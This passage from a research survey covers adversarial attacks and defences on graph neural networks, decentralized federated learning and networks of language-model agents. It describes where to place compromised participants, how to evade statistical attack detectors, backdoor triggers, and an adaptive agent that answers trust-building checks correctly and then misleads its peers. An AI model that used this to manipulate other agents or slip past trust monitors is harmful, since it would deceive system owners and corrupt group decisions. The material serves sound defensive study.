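Take leaf 7 in the twelve-node graph, with an 85% chance that the walker continues at each step. Suppose the difference in logits is +1 at R and leaves 7 and 8, and −3 at leaf 9. The walker spends 13% of its time at leaf 9, so the margin is 1 − 4 × 0.13 = 0.48. If the attacker may add one outgoing link from leaf 7 to leaf 8 or 9, the link to leaf 9 lowers the margin most. The walker then spends 22.5% of its time at leaf 9, and the margin falls to 0.10. This is still positive, so the prediction is certified against both options. If the difference at leaf 9 were −4, the same link would flip the prediction.

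Real graphs have too many possible combinations of link changes to check each one. Bojchevski and Günnemann treat the differences in logits as rewards that the walker collects. Their algorithm computes the expected reward from each node, makes the link changes that most help the attacker, and repeats until nothing improves. When the only limits are on the number of changes per node, the algorithm finds the exact worst case, so every node is either certified or has a known successful attack. A limit on the total number of changes makes the problem NP-hard, so they compute a lower bound on the margin instead. A node is still certified if this bound is positive, but if it is negative, a successful attack may or may not exist.

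Many more nodes could be certified when attackers could only delete edges than when they could also add them. Making the walker return sooner, which reduces the influence of other nodes, improved robustness and lowered accuracy by at most 0.5%. Training the model to increase its worst-case margins raised the share of certified nodes by around 13% at the attack strength used in training. It also slightly improved predictions on the clean graph.

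### One attack must serve for all targets

Counting the nodes that are individually certified underestimates a model's robustness, because it lets the attacker alter the graph differently for each target. Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues (2023), in *Collective Robustness Certificates*, require a single altered graph. An existing certificate supplies, for each node $n$, the smallest number of changes $p_n$ against which it gives no guarantee. The attacker places $b_i$ changes at node $i$, and the collective certificate solves

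$$\max \sum_n t_n \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{i \in \text{range}(n)} b_i \ge p_n t_n, \quad \sum_i b_i \le r, \quad t_n \in \{0,1\}$$

The range of $n$ contains every node whose input can affect $n$, and $r$ is the total budget. Nodes beyond this maximum keep their predictions whatever the attacker does.

Suppose that a one-layer model runs on the twelve-node graph and each prediction is guaranteed against one feature change within range but not two.

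| Total changes allowed | Guaranteed predictions, counted separately | Guaranteed predictions, collective | A worst placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | Any |
| 2 | 0 | 5 | Two at P |
| 3 | 0 | 4 | One each at P, Q and leaf 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | Two at P, two at R |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | One each at P, Q and leaf 1, two at R |

The method can also limit how many nodes the attacker controls, which is Ma and colleagues' node budget. If the attacker controls one node, five predictions in this example stay guaranteed no matter how many changes the attacker makes at that node. Schuchardt and colleagues likewise found on Cora-ML that the certified share stopped falling once the attacker had used up the individual budgets of the controlled nodes.

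For a GCN on Citeseer, the collective certificate raised the average certified budget from 7 to 352 feature deletions across the whole graph. This average gives more weight to budgets at which more nodes remain certified. With a different underlying certificate, the average for feature additions rose from 17 to 971. On Cora-ML, where the attacker could also delete edges, at least half of the predictions remained certified against up to 39 feature deletions, compared with 6 when each prediction was certified separately.

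The gain disappears if the attacker can add arbitrary edges, since one new edge can bring any node within range of any other. In practice, the program allows fractional changes to run faster, and the guarantee remains valid but becomes more conservative. Any improvement in the underlying certificates carries over directly. More recently, Hou and colleagues used randomized smoothing to certify BBRW and obtained stronger guarantees than for an ordinary GCN.

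### Which nodes to protect

An operator who can secure or verify only a few accounts might start with those an attacker would choose. *Error and attack tolerance* and similar studies of node removal suggest that these are hubs, and *Adversarial Immunization for Certifiable Robustness on Graphs* (2020) applies the idea of immunisation to certified robustness. But an attacker's first choices are not always the best nodes to protect, because the attacker can switch to others.

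The table uses the earlier attack, in which a one-layer averaging model misclassifies any node that receives more than 0.3 of the change. The attacker alters the best two unprotected nodes.

| Protected nodes | Attacker's best remaining pair | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | P and R | 9 |
| P and R | Q and leaf 7 | 7 |
| P and Q | R and leaf 1 | 4 |
| Random pair | Varies | 8.6 on average |

Protecting P alone doesn't reduce the damage, because Q reaches the same six leaves. Protecting both hubs cuts the damage by more than half, even though together they make a poor attack set. A defender should therefore evaluate whole sets of protected nodes, assuming that the attacker will respond to each set.

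The degree caps in the 2020 experiments by Ma and colleagues suggest what protecting hubs could achieve. Moving from the 10% to the 30% cap amounts to securing another fifth of the network. Against GC-RWCS, this raised the JK-Net's accuracy by 6.4 points on Cora, 2.4 on Citeseer and 7.1 on Pubmed, which is modest for so many nodes. The experiments didn't test putting random nodes off limits, so they don't show how much of the gain came from protecting hubs in particular.

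Influence scores can also form part of a model. *RW-NSGCN* (He, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) uses PageRank and a related random-walk score to select nodes far from a given node, then subtracts their features from that node's state. This is meant to make predictions more stable, but it doesn't prevent anyone from tampering with the high-scoring nodes.

### Detecting an attack

Monitoring works only if an attack changes the graph detectably. Researchers usually test for such changes by comparing graph statistics, such as the degree distribution, before and after the attack. *On Measuring Unnoticeability of Graph Adversarial Attacks* (Jo, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) shows that four of these tests are easy to evade. The attacker generated four times as many candidate edges as needed, then added those that least disturbed the statistic. This cut the noticeability scores by 64% to 100% and reduced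 the attack's effect on accuracy by at most two percentage points. With this evasion, the scores stayed near zero until the added edges amounted to at least 5% of the original number, and no test reached statistical significance below 10%.

Jo and colleagues' alternative, HideNSeek, trains a GNN to score how likely each edge is to be part of an attack. Noticeability is the probability that a random attack edge gets a higher score than a random original edge. Unlike a comparison of overall distributions, this measure can be high even when there are few attack edges. The edge scorer beat eleven other methods in 23 of 28 comparisons. Removing the edges it flagged also made GNNs more accurate on attacked graphs, by up to 12.4% over the best competing method.

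These results mainly concern altered edges, although Jo and colleagues also extend their measure to features. An attacker who changes only features leaves every degree and clustering statistic unchanged. Some feature attacks would still be easy to catch. For example, checking that Cora's features are all 0 or 1 would expose the 2021 attacks by Ma and colleagues, though not GAIM.

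## Compromised participants in networks of learners and language-model agents

A GNN's nodes are entries in one operator's data, but in other message-passing systems each node is a separate computer or language-model agent that an attacker can take over completely. These systems often run for many rounds instead of two or three layers, so distance delays an attacker's influence more than it blocks it. A compromised participant can also ignore what it receives and repeat its own message every round. The attacker's position still matters, but the best positions depend on how participants combine messages.

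### How peers average models

In federated learning, each participant trains a copy of a model on its own data and shares only the copy's parameters. In the standard version, a server averages all the copies and sends back the result. *Optimizing Byzantine Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning* (Gabrielli and Tolomei, 2026) points out that it makes no difference which participants an attacker controls in this version, because each is one averaging step from all the others.

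Decentralized federated learning has no server, and participants exchange parameters directly with their neighbours. Piaseczny, Ruzomberka and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Adversarial Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning Networks*, study a system in which each honest participant $i$ updates its parameters $x_i$ roughly as follows:

$$x_i^{(t)} = \frac{1}{d_i} \sum_{j \in N(i)} x_j^{(t-1)} - \eta\, y_i^{(t-1)}$$

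Here $N(i)$ contains $i$ and the participants that send to it, $d_i$ is the size of $N(i)$, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $y_i$ is an estimate of the direction of change that would raise the overall loss most. The first term is the averaging step of a GCN, applied to model parameters instead of node features. Compromised participants ignore their neighbours' models, train on images altered to increase the loss and send out the resulting model in every round.

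### Central, random or far apart

In 2023, Piaseczny and colleagues compared three ways to place the compromised participants: at random, at the nodes with the highest eigenvector centrality, and far apart. MaxSpAN-FL, their method for spacing attackers out, draws a region of nearby nodes around every node. With five attackers, each region covers about a fifth of the network. The method picks the first attacker at random, then repeatedly adds the node whose region overlaps least with those of the attackers already chosen.

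Piaseczny, Ruzomberka and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning*, add a hybrid method that starts from the spaced-out placement, then may move each attacker to the neighbouring node with the highest eigenvector centrality, sometimes more than once. The probability of a move depends on how unequal the network's degrees are and how often the attacker's neighbours are connected to each other. This favours nodes that are central in their own part of the network but far from the other attackers.

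In the main tests, 25 participants learned to sort pictures of clothing into ten classes, and five were compromised. The table gives the honest participants' final accuracy in percent, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack. In a geometric network, participants have random positions on a square and link to those nearby, as wireless devices might. Preferential-attachment networks are scale-free, with a few hubs.

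| Placement | Geometric, 2023 | Geometric, 2025 | Preferential attachment, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 22.3 | 21.4 | 21.1 |
| Eigenvector centrality | 34.8 | 34.3 | 19.3 |
| Far apart | 19.6 | 20.6 | Slightly above 20.4 |
| Hybrid | Not tested | 19.9 | 20.4 |

On geometric networks, choosing the most central nodes is much worse than choosing at random. The most central nodes can be close together and affect the same participants, as P and Q do in the twelve-node graph. Spacing attackers out beats random placement by only one to three percentage points, so avoiding a cluster matters more than finding the most even spread. But spaced-out attackers work faster. They brought accuracy to its lowest level after about 60 rounds, and the other placements tested in 2023 had not brought it that low after 100.

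The ranking changes with the network:

- On networks with random links, where most nodes are similar, the 2023 placements differed by less than one point.
- On sparse preferential-attachment networks, eigenvector centrality did best, and the two spacing methods caused about 4% less total accuracy loss over the run. At medium density random placement won, and on the densest networks the spacing methods beat it by about 15%.
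- With a single attacker among ten participants, eigenvector centrality beat the hybrid by 13%, since one attacker has no partner to overlap with.
- Choosing by degree did worse than random choice on geometric networks, but came second to eigenvector centrality on preferential-attachment ones.

The 2025 paper also reports that the hybrid did 679% better than the next best method on a geometric network with 25 participants and two attackers. The next best method caused about 13% as much loss, so the figure may be due as much to weak alternatives as to a strong hybrid. The differences between placements also shrank when each participant had pictures from only three classes.

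An attacker's map of the network may be out of date. Piaseczny and colleagues tested this in 2025 by making nodes and links fail at random after the attacker had chosen which nodes to compromise. On geometric networks, the model's final accuracy under the hybrid attack rose from 21.9% at the lowest failure rates to 27.6% at the highest, though the spacing methods remained the strongest attacks. On preferential-attachment networks, random placement led to the lowest final accuracy except at the lowest failure rates.

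The 2025 paper argues mathematically that eigenvector centrality is not the best guide, by deriving a lower bound on the damage and showing that picking the most central nodes need not maximise it. But the proof assumes that every participant has the same number of neighbours. In a connected network like this, all nodes have the same eigenvector centrality, so the argument can't explain why ranking nodes by centrality fails on geometric networks.

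### A score for the whole set

Gabrielli and Tolomei derive a score from the averaging process itself. In their system, neighbours $i$ and $j$ give each other's models the weight $W_{ij} = 1/(1+\max(k_i,k_j))$, and each participant gives the rest of its weight to its own model. If every compromised participant adds the same disturbance in each round, the average exposure of the honest participants $H$ to the compromised set $B$ after $T$ rounds is

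$$\Phi_T(B) = \frac{1}{|H|} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \sum_{i \in H} \sum_{k \in B} (W^t)_{ik}$$

This is closely related to RWCS, but it adds up all rounds and counts only influence on honest participants. The second difference is crucial here. Because $W$ is symmetric, its columns sum to 1 as well as its rows, so every node has exactly the same total influence and RWCS would rank them all equally. For a set of $m$ compromised participants,

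$$\sum_{i \in H} \sum_{k \in B} (W^t)_{ik} = m - \sum_{i \in B} \sum_{k \in B} (W^t)_{ik}$$

The best set is therefore the one that keeps the least influence within the set. Hubs do well because they pass on most of their influence. In the twelve-node graph, P keeps 1/7 of its influence after one round, while leaf 1 keeps 5/7. Distance helps because attackers far apart seldom influence each other. After one round, P and Q have sent 1.71 units of influence to other nodes, compared with 1.61 for P and R. After two rounds, P and R have sent more, 3.21 units compared with 3.18, because some of the influence of P and Q has now reached the other hub.

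Gabrielli and Tolomei maximise the score greedily and sometimes refine the result by swapping nodes. They tested this method on networks of 50 participants, five of them compromised, which learned to recognise handwritten digits over 30 rounds. The table gives the accuracy loss in percentage points, averaged over five runs. In the table, "Far apart" refers to MaxSpAN-FL.

| Network | Random | Degree | Eigenvector centrality | Far apart | Greedy score |
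|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring of tight groups | 18.2 | 18.4 | 14.3 | 20.9 | 21.0 |
| Densely linked groups | 19.8 | 19.9 | 18.5 | 20.7 | 20.9 |
| Scale-free | 14.1 | 19.6 | 18.4 | 17.1 | 20.2 |
| Communities with unequal degrees | 16.1 | 20.6 | 19.7 | 16.5 | 21.3 |
| Core and periphery | 13.1 | 19.3 | 18.8 | 17.1 | 20.6 |
| Geometric | 15.2 | 15.3 | 9.1 | 18.4 | 20.8 |

Degree works well on networks with pronounced hubs, and spacing on those made of similar groups. The greedy score does best on all six networks, but its confidence interval always overlaps the best simple rule's. Its main benefit is that the attacker doesn't have to know which simple rule suits the network.

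The differences were larger for a backdoor attack whose trigger was a small white square in the image. On the scale-free network, honest participants' models gave the attacker's label to 56% of test images with the square when the compromised participants were chosen by greedy score, 50% when they were chosen by degree and 20% when they were chosen at random. On the geometric network, the figures were 50%, 29% and 32%.

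Gabrielli and Tolomei assume that the network never changes and that the attacker knows all of it. They derive the score for plain averaging but report that the placements remain effective when honest participants use aggregation rules designed to resist outliers.

### A model of stubborn opinions

Language-model agents exchange text, which has no obvious average. Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, nevertheless describe their discussions with a simple averaging model that Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published in 1990 to explain how people revise their opinions in groups. An agent's opinion $b_i$ is a list of probabilities for the possible answers to a question. In each round it becomes

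$$b_i(t+1) = \gamma_i s_i + (1-\gamma_i)\Big[\alpha_i b_i(t) + (1-\alpha_i) \sum_j w_{ij}\, b_j(t)\Big]$$

The agent's original opinion is $s_i$, and its stubbornness $\gamma_i$ is the weight that this opinion always retains. The parameter $\alpha_i$ is how strongly the agent holds to its current opinion, and the weights $w_{ij}$, which sum to 1, set how much each neighbour's opinion counts relative to the others. When $\gamma_i = 0$ and $\alpha_i = 0$, the agent's new opinion is the weighted average of its neighbours' opinions.

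Suppose the attacker never changes its opinion and all honest agents have the same $\gamma$ and $\alpha$. What matters in the long run is a single number between 0 and 1, the peer pull:

$$\psi = \frac{(1-\gamma)(1-\alpha)}{1-(1-\gamma)\alpha}$$

If the attacker is at the hub of a star, each leaf listens only to the attacker and settles at $(1-\psi)s_i + \psi s_a$, where $s_a$ is the attacker's opinion. An attacker at a leaf has to influence the hub first, in competition with the other leaves, and the hub then passes on a weakened version. For $N$ agents that give the attacker attention $w$ wherever they hear it alongside others, Abedini and colleagues calculate the attacker's share of the group's average opinion:

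$$r_{\text{hub}} = \frac{1+(N-1)\psi}{N}, \qquad r_{\text{complete}} = \frac{1}{N} + \frac{(N-1)w\psi}{N\,(1-\psi(1-w))}, \qquad r_{\text{leaf}} = \frac{1}{N} + \frac{w\psi\,(1+(N-2)\psi)}{N\,(1-\psi^2(1-w))}$$

The table applies these formulas to six agents that divide their attention equally. In a complete network, every agent hears all the others. The attacker's own opinion always contributes one sixth, or about 0.17.

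| Peer pull $\psi$ | Attacker at hub | Complete network | Attacker at leaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the last row, honest agents have no lasting attachment to their original opinions, and one stubborn agent eventually converts everyone. Its position in the network affects only how long this takes. When agents divide their attention equally, a hub attacker's share falls towards $\psi$ as the group grows, and the other two shares fall towards zero.

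### Hubs and leaves with live agents

To test the model, Abedini and colleagues had groups of agents discuss multiple-choice questions for ten rounds and report their probabilities in each round. The agents never saw the model's equations. Fitted afterwards, the model explained 85% to 98% of the variation in opinions, depending on the language model and the dataset. When fitted only to the first seven rounds, it explained 77% to 97% of the variation in the last three. This second test is fairly easy, because opinions usually settle within ten rounds, so a forecast of no change might also do well.

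In their attack tests, Abedini and colleagues instructed one agent in each group of six to defend a wrong answer. They counted how often honest agents switched from a right answer to a wrong one by round ten, using only questions that the whole group answered correctly without an attacker. This attack success rate, averaged over six language models, two datasets and four types of honest agent, was 0.65 with the attacker at the hub of a star, 0.33 in a complete network and 0.24 with the attacker at a leaf. The order matches the theory and was the same across model families, although some models were much easier to mislead than others. Increasing the group from four to eight agents generally made attacks less successful but didn't fully offset the attacker's advantage at the hub.

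Chataigner, Arzaghi and colleagues (2026), in *Corrupting Ties*, found a similar difference between hub and leaf agents using another method. They had groups of five agents make yes-or-no predictions about people, such as whether someone earns more than $50,000. In one round, they replaced selected agents' responses with a sexist answer, then counted how many later decisions changed. In a star of Qwen3-8B agents, altering the hub's response changed about 27% of the leaves' decisions and 22% of the hub's own final decisions. Altering one to three leaves' responses changed almost nothing, and altering all four changed about 13.5% of the hub's decisions.

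In these star networks, however, the central agent speaks first and last, so its advantage may come partly from speaking order. Order matters on its own in a chain of agents. With one Gemma model, altering the first agent changed 17% of later decisions and altering the fourth changed 30%, because fewer agents remained to correct the error before the final decision. The changes didn't always favour the attacker. Qwen3-8B tended to adopt the inserted answer, while the same Gemma model tended to move away from it in chains. In densely connected groups, few decisions changed unless the attacker altered four of the five agents.

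When an attacker targets one agent, its distance from that agent matters, as it does for a target node in a GNN. *Topology Matters* (2025) measures how much information leaks from one agent's memory to an attacker elsewhere in the network. With six agents in a circle, the leakage rate was 29% when the attacker was next to the target, 15% at two steps and 6% on the opposite side.

### Adjusting trust

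Based on the model, one defense is to reduce the attention $w$ that honest agents give the attacker. Abedini and colleagues do this with trust scores. The system's owner sometimes asks questions with known answers and checks each agent's response before the discussion begins. The owner then labels every agent's messages with its score and instructs the other agents to give more weight to trusted peers than to a simple majority.

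In the warm-up version, ten questions at the start determine the scores, which then stay fixed. An agent's score is the square of its accuracy, so 80% accuracy gives 0.64. In the sparse version, every agent starts at 0.5 and the owner updates the scores on a random 20% of the questions. A combined version starts with the warm-up and continues with the random updates. The table gives the attack success rate for each, averaged over hub, leaf and complete networks. An adaptive attacker answers the warm-up questions correctly, then attacks.

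| Attacker and defence | Ministral 3 14B | Qwen3 235B | GPT-5 mini | GPT-OSS 120B | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attacker, no defence | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Ordinary attacker, sparse | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| Ordinary attacker, warm-up | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Adaptive attacker, warm-up | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.46 |
| Adaptive attacker, combined | 0.36 | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

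Warm-up scores work well against an attacker who is wrong from the start, but they are much worse than no defence against one who earns trust first. With GPT-OSS 120B, they raise the second attacker's success rate to 0.95, about ten times the rate without a defence. Continued random checks remove most of this damage, but for three of the five models, the adaptive attacker still succeeds more often against both defences together than an ordinary attacker does against no defence.

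Even when it works, the defence requires the owner to have questions that resemble the real ones and have known answers. The owner must also be trusted to see every agent's answers and change what the others read. Abedini and colleagues acknowledge that this departs from their original threat model of open networks with no one in charge.

It is unclear how much trust scores help against an attacker at a hub. In the formula for $r_{\text{hub}}$, the attacker's share doesn't depend on $w$, because the hub is each leaf's only neighbor. A low score might still lead a leaf to rely on its own answer, but the averages in the table don't show whether it does.

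Another defence, *BlindGuard* (Miao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), does not need known answers. It trains a detector on ordinary discussions, using artificial noise to imitate attacks. The detector turns each agent's response into a list of numbers, combines it with its neighbours' responses and the group average, and flags the agents least similar to the rest, whose links are then cut. This relies on attackers standing out, so an honest agent with an unusual but correct answer could also be cut off. In a star network, cutting off the hub would leave the other agents unable to communicate.

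### How many agents it takes to overturn a convention

Groups of five or six agents are small compared with some that already exist. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) mentions an incident in July 2026 in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The paper's own simulations use up to 100,000 agents, and its tests of placement use 10,000.

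The agents play the naming game, in which two neighbours meet, each says one of two words, and they succeed if the words match. Each agent remembers its last five meetings. Querying language models for every meeting would be too expensive, so Passaro and colleagues use policies that an earlier study extracted from Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and Phi-4. Each policy gives the probability that the model would choose each word when a possible memory was described to it. With two words and up to five remembered meetings, there are 1,365 possible memories, so each simulated agent is in effect a table of 1,365 probabilities.

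The attack starts with a population that agrees on one of two words, except for a committed minority that always says the other. The critical mass is the smallest share of committed agents that converts the population in at least half of the runs. Passaro and colleagues tested 11 pairs of words in both directions, placing the committed agents at the highest-degree, random or lowest-degree nodes. They used two networks in which every agent has at least four neighbours. One has very unequal degrees, with hubs of up to 100 neighbours, and the other has more even degrees. The table gives the critical mass as a percentage of the population.

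| Committed agents placed at | Unequal network, median | Unequal network, mean | More even network, median | More even network, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubs | 2.6 | 9.0 | 6.4 | 14.5 |
| Random nodes | 16.0 | 21.1 | 12.8 | 19.0 |
| Low-degree nodes | 34.9 | 36.6 | 15.4 | 21.3 |

At the median, an attacker who can use the hubs of the unequal network needs about a sixth as many agents as one who places them at random. An attacker restricted to ordinary, low-degree positions needs more than twice as many as with random placement. The three placements ranked in the same order in every condition, apart from ties.

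Most of this difference may come from how often agents meet. Each meeting uses a randomly chosen edge, so an agent with ten times as many neighbours takes part in ten times as many meetings. On the unequal network, the best-connected 2.5% of agents average 55 neighbours, compared with 8.6 for the whole population, so they fill about 16% of the places in meetings. A random 16% of agents fill 16% of the places, and the least-connected 35% fill about 17%. On the more even network, a similar estimate gives about 13% for all three placements. At the median, the critical mass is therefore a nearly constant share of places in meetings, wherever the committed agents are. This is a rough calculation from medians that combine very different conditions, but it suggests that limiting how often any agent can interact might remove much of a hub's advantage.

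The critical mass also depends heavily on the language model and the choice of words. Each model tends to be biased toward one word in a pair, and a convention based on that word is usually harder to overturn. The table gives the median critical mass on the unequal network with random placement.

| Policy extracted from | Overturning the preferred word (%) | Overturning the other word (%) |
|---|---|---|
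| QwQ-32B | 37.1 | 14.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25.6 | 0.1 |
| Phi-4 | 21.1 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4o | 15.4 | 9.0 |

Llama is the main case in which careful placement brought little benefit. For six of the nine word pairs with a convention to overturn, between 1 and 32 committed agents out of 10,000 were enough to replace the less preferred word, so their position hardly mattered. For two other pairs, the less preferred word stopped being the convention even without an attack. Some conventions changed only when every agent was committed, but this happened only when the attacker filled the low-degree positions first.

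Models also differ in whether a sparse network is easier to attack than one in which everyone can meet. With random placement, overturning the preferred word among Phi-4 agents took 29% of the population when everyone could meet and 13% when each agent had only four neighbours. Among Llama agents, the share needed was higher in the sparse network, rising from 24% to 31%.

The extracted policies reproduced live simulations closely in the earlier study, but they can't represent an agent that reasons about a stubborn neighbour, checks its claims or stops talking to it. The four models are also much older than those now in use. Choosing between two words has no correct answer, so the honest agents have no evidence to help them resist. In the six-agent tests, honest agents could recognise that the attacker was wrong, but they often gave in. Passaro and colleagues ranked nodes only by degree, so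 their results don't show whether spacing out the committed agents, or choosing hubs far from each other, would reduce the critical mass further.

An attacker may also be unable to find the hubs. Abedini and colleagues assume the attacker doesn't know the network, and they assign the attacker's position themselves. An attacker might get around this with the one-hop method from the seeding trials, which picks a random contact of a random agent. On the unequal network, an agent found this way would have about 19 neighbours on average, compared with 8.6 for a randomly chosen agent. None of these studies tests how much of the hubs' advantage that would give an attacker.
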